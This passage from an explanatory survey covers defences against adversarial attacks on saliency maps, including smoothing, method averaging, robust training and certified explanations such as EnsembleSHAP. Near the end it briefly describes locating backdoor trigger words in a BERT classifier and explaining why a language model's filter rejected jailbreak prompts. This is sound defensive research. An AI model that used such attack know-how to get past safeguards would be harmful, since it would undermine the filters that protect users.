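$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x - \eta)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta / \lVert w \rVert}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\eta) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\eta/2} + e^{-\beta\eta/2})^2}$$

The left side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, and the right side is the gradient of the softplus version. The ReLU's gradient is $w$ when the unit is on and zero otherwise, so the average is $w$ times the share of noisy copies in which the unit is on. For noise with the density $p_\beta$, that share equals the slope of softplus. The density looks much like a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$, so a lower $\beta$ means more noise.

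The theorem holds only for one layer. In a deeper network, SmoothGrad's input noise disturbs all the layers together, whereas β-smoothing softens each unit separately. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that the two methods still give visually similar maps. β-smoothing takes much less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs both for every noisy copy of the input.

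The first test applied smoothing to images that an attacker had made for the unsmoothed maps. Lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map for all six explanation methods. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad also brought it back.

They then ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed maps. The resulting maps were further from their targets than without smoothing, even though the changes to the images were at least as large. These results appear only as plots, but they show that smoothing makes a targeted attack harder even when the attacker knows about it.

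The comparison is not quite even, because most searches against β-smoothed maps ran for 200 to 500 steps, while most against the ordinary maps ran for 1,500, usually with a larger step size. A longer search against the smoothed maps might have come closer to the target.

### Which network does a smoothed map explain?

An obvious objection to β-smoothing is that the prediction comes from one network and the map from another. At high $\beta$ the two networks barely differ, but the defence depends on a low $\beta$ of about 1. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack at $\beta = 30$ instead of 10, because at smaller values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map.

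They also found that at low $\beta$ the gradient map looks more like the maps from guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. This resemblance is worrying because earlier tests found that guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution depend little on the weights of a network's later layers. A randomisation test would show whether the smoothed maps have the same fault.

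The max function also shows how a user who sets $\beta$ too low can get a stable map that is wrong. The table above smooths only the unit that causes the flip, but the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has two units, and β-smoothing replaces both. At $\beta = 1$ the gradient is then about (0.50, 0.23) at both inputs. The map no longer flips, but it gives the first feature about twice as much credit as the second, even though max is symmetric in the two. At $\beta = 10$ the map at (1.00, 0.99) is about (0.52, 0.47), which is reasonable.

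SmoothGrad is less open to the objection because it averages gradients of the deployed network itself, taken at nearby inputs. If the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first feature is larger in 53% of the noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99), so SmoothGrad gives about (0.53, 0.47). This accurately describes the deployed function around the input, but not at the exact input. The same defence applies to β-smoothing only for one layer, the case the theorem covers.

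Alternatively, a developer could deploy the softplus network and use it for both the prediction and the map. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Ghorbani and colleagues retrained a small network with softplus and lost no accuracy, but they didn't try it on a large one.

### Combining several methods

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the maps from several explanation methods. Suppose a user averages five maps, each with scores that add up to 1, and an attacker replaces one without changing the others. The average then changes only a fifth as much as the replaced map.

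This works best if an attack on one method doesn't affect the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this for joint attacks. Inputs made to preserve the CAM map changed it by only 0.05 on average, but they changed the map from MASK, the method that searches for the best cover, by 0.18. Ordinary adversarial examples changed the two maps by 0.22 and 0.28, so the joint attack was hidden in the CAM map but still partly visible in the MASK map.

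An attack that makes explanation methods disagree would be easier to detect by comparing their saliency maps than by averaging them, because averaging obscures the disagreement. However, these methods often disagree even without an attack, so a user would need to know how much disagreement is normal.

An attacker who knows which explanation methods are averaged can include all of them in the loss. The average of several differentiable maps is also differentiable, so the same search still works but takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem and leave it for later work.

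### Training the network for stable maps

A developer can also train the network so that small changes to the input don't move its maps. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, did this by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\Big[\ell_{\text{cls}}(x, y) + \lambda\, \lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

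Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the loss for the label, $g$ is the gradient map, and $\tilde{x}$ is a copy of the picture an attacker has altered to change the map. The developer uses $\lambda$ to set how much stable maps matter relative to correct labels.

To make $\tilde{x}$, they adapted the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues so that it limits the Euclidean length of the change. They also improved the attack by starting it from several random points and halving its step whenever the next step would change the label, which lets it search up to the boundary between two classes.

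One experiment compared three small networks for handwritten digits, all with softplus units, under the same attack. The score is the top-$k$ intersection, with $k$ set to a quarter of the pixels, so two unrelated maps would score about 25%.

| Training | Top-$k$ intersection after the attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% |
| Adversarial training for the label | 58.5% |
| Adversarial training for the map | Over 80% |

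Accuracy fell only slightly, even when $\lambda$ was very large. Since the networks already used softplus, the maps describe the same network that makes the predictions, so the objection to smoothing doesn't apply.

This was the right kind of test, because the attacker worked on the finished network and had access to its weights. But the attack was the same one the network had trained against, and a different one might do better. The method also takes a lot of computation, because training has to run an attack on every batch of pictures, with up to three starts of 15 steps each, and each step needs second derivatives. Levine and colleagues used only small digit images, so their result doesn't show whether the method would work on photographs.

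Chen and colleagues proposed a related approach in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, also in 2019. Another option is to penalise the Hessian directly, because the gradient map can't change quickly where the second derivatives are small. But for a colour photograph with 150,528 features, the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries, so training can only use a summary or an estimate of it.

Zhang and colleagues trained the explanation method instead of the classifier. They used a method in which a second network draws the map, and gave that network a reward for drawing *different* maps for an original picture and for the same picture after a joint attack:

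$$\ell_{\text{aid}}(x) = -\lVert g(x) - g(\mathcal{A}(x)) \rVert_1$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the attacked picture and training lowers $\ell_{\text{aid}}$ along with the usual loss. They call this adversarial interpretation distillation.

The sign is opposite to that in Levine and colleagues' penalty because the attacks are different. A good map should stay the same when an attacker keeps the label, but change when the attacker changes the label, which reveals the attack. Training for one of these goals doesn't guarantee the other, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but useless for detecting a joint attack.

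After this training, the joint attack could no longer keep the maps close to the originals, while the maps for ordinary pictures hardly changed. The trained method also responded more strongly to random noise that caused the classifier to make errors. The classifier isn't retrained, so its accuracy doesn't change. Again, the test used the same attack as the training.

### Why robust networks have clearer maps

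Levine and colleagues noticed that adversarial training to protect the predicted label produced high-quality saliency maps but hardly made them more stable. Other researchers had already seen this improvement in quality. Gradient maps from adversarially trained networks tend to show recognisable parts of the object, while those from ordinary networks often look like static.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $z^\top x$. Its gradient map is $z$ for every picture. The smallest change that flips the label has the length

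$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z^\top x|}{\lVert z \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert \cdot |\cos \delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the picture and the map. The more the map points in the same direction as the picture, the harder it is to flip the label. Take a picture with two pixels, (3, 4). If the classifier's weights are also (3, 4), an attacker needs a change of length 5. If they are (4, −2), a change of length 0.89 is enough.

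Etmann and colleagues call $|\nabla S^\top x| / \lVert \nabla S \rVert$ the alignment between the picture and its map. In this linear case it equals the robustness, so a robust classifier must have a map that resembles the picture. A real network also has biases, and its gradient differs from one input to the next, which both weaken the link between alignment and robustness.

To test how closely alignment tracks robustness, researchers trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ImageNet at seven settings. They penalised large gradients of the loss, which makes labels harder to change, and varied the strength of the penalty. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, but on the digits it rose and then levelled off.

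For individual ImageNet photographs, researchers found no correlation between how clear the saliency map was and how hard the label was to change. A doctor who sees a clear map therefore can't conclude that the label for that scan would be hard to change.

A clear map can still be unstable. Alignment depends on the distance to the nearest picture with another label, while an attack on the explanation exploits how quickly the gradient changes direction. The digit experiment of Levine and colleagues shows that these two properties do not always go together. Alignment also measures how much a map looks like the picture, so a map can score well by reproducing the picture's outline. Some crisp maps in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues were misleading because their outlines came more from the photograph than from the network. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with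 interpretability.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse connection, whether shaping a network's gradient maps can make its labels harder to change. Using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they trained new networks to have gradient maps similar to those of an adversarially trained network. The new networks' labels became harder to change, and more so when the target maps came from SmoothGrad. The method requires an adversarially trained network to begin with, so they don't offer it as a practical defence, and it protects the label rather than the map.

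### Proving that a map can't change much

Testing a defence can only show that it withstood the attacks that were tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every change up to a given size, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

One kind of certificate for the gradient map of a ReLU network is simple in principle. The map stays exactly the same until the input reaches a crease, so the distance to the nearest crease is a safe radius. Lee and colleagues calculated such distances in 2019. For the max function at (1.00, 0.99), the radius is 0.007.

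Levine and colleagues wanted a certificate that also works for large networks and other explanation methods. They modified SmoothGrad to create Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the picture, this method gives a 1 to the pixel values with the largest gradients (the top 10%, say) and a 0 to all the others. A pixel value's final score is the share of copies in which it got a 1.

A small change to the picture can't shift these shares much, because the cloud of noisy copies around the altered picture mostly overlaps with the cloud around the original. If one pixel value has the share $a$ and another has the smaller share $b$, the first is certain to stay ahead when

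$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge b$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\rho$ is the Euclidean length of the largest change that the certificate covers. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, a pixel value with 80% of the votes stays ahead of any that has 70% or less.

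The certificate for the whole map follows from comparing two scores. Suppose that $k = 10$ and that the gap between the 7th and 13th highest scores is wide enough that nothing ranked 13th or lower can overtake any of the top 7. Then at least 7 of the old top 10 survive. If fewer did, the new top 10 would contain at least four newcomers. At most three of them could have ranked 11th to 13th, so at least one would have ranked 14th or lower. But that one can't have overtaken any of the old top 7, so all 7 must still be in the top 10, which is a contradiction.

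The user can only estimate the shares from a limited number of copies. With 50 copies, a common choice for SmoothGrad, an estimate for an ImageNet picture could be off by 40 percentage points, which makes the certificate useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to about 3 points at a confidence level of 95%. Allowing for this error lowers the safe limit in the example from 70% to 63%. Using that many copies requires thousands of gradient calculations for a single map.

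On 64 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, ordinary SmoothGrad, rescaled to fit the theorem, had almost no certified overlap in the top 20% of pixels, while the voting version had a meaningful guarantee. These certificates are for $\rho = 0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

But 0.03 is a very small change, enough to move only 58 of a photograph's 150,528 pixel values by one step each on the scale from 0 to 255. The certificate does not cover attacks as large as those by Ghorbani and colleagues, which could move every value by up to 8 steps. That is a change of length 12, about 400 times as long.

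To test larger changes, Levine and colleagues ran their own attack on CIFAR-10 against a slightly softened version of the vote that has usable gradients. The softened vote resisted the attack much better than SmoothGrad did. The attacker knew about the defence but computed the attack on a separately trained softplus network and used fewer noisy copies than the defender, so a stronger attack seems possible.

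A variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients did about as well in this test, although its largest certified overlap on ImageNet was 0.023%. A method without a useful certificate is therefore not necessarily easier to attack, since its robustness may just be harder to prove.

Later work in this direction includes smoothing-based certificates by Wang and Kong (2024) and by Anani and colleagues (2025). Wang and Jia (2026) write in *EnsembleSHAP* that the theoretical work on robust explanations deals largely with attacks that leave the prediction unchanged.

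### Guaranteeing that altered words show up

Wang and Jia prove a result for the opposite case, in which the attacker changes the label and tries to keep the altered words out of the explanation. They say theirs is the first such proof.

Their method applies to classifiers that decide by vote. The system makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each at random, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. Developers already use such voting because a few altered words can affect only the copies in which they are visible. EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes. A word's score is

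$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\, \Pr\big(\text{copy gets the winning label} \mid \text{word } i \text{ is visible}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of words. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote.

An attacker who flips the vote leaves a trace in these scores. Suppose a text has ten words and each copy shows two of them, which gives 45 possible pairs. Before the attack, 30 pairs lead to "negative" and 15 to "positive". The attacker replaces one word, which appears in nine pairs. For "positive" to win, at least eight of those nine must switch to it. Every other word shares only one pair with the replaced word, so its number of "positive" pairs can rise by at most one. Before the attack, words averaged three "positive" pairs each, so the replaced word will probably rank highest.

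More generally, the certificate guarantees that if an attacker flips the label by changing at most $T$ words, at least a certain number of the changed words are among the $e$ words with the highest scores. This minimum depends on the text and on how one-sided the original vote was. The guarantee holds however much each word is changed.

Wang and Jia tested this with BERT on film reviews and news items, hiding 80% of the words. They computed the certificates using 10,000 copies of each text and a 99% confidence level. They plot the share of changed words that the explanation is certified to include. This share falls when the attacker may change more words and rises when the explanation lists more. The rise is partly automatic, since an explanation that listed every word would include all the changed ones.

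Wang and Jia also measured how many altered words EnsembleSHAP finds in practice. In film reviews with a backdoor trigger, its five highest-scored words included 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP, because they computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier rather than for the vote. They did this because Shapley values for the vote would take a million classifications per text, with 1,000 altered inputs and 1,000 copies of each. EnsembleSHAP adds about 0.03 seconds to a system that already votes.

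The same idea can explain why a language model's filter rejected a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a harmful answer past the model's safeguards. The advantage is smaller there. For one well-known type of jailbreak, the ten highest-scored words contained 58% of the words in the harmful request, compared with 57% for Shapley values.

The attacks in these experiments tried only to change the label, not to keep the altered words out of the explanation. The evidence for protection against an attacker who tries to do both is the certificate, which holds for any attacker who changes at most $T$ words. The certificate doesn't cover the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, which leaves the label unchanged, and it doesn't help with classifiers that decide in a single pass.
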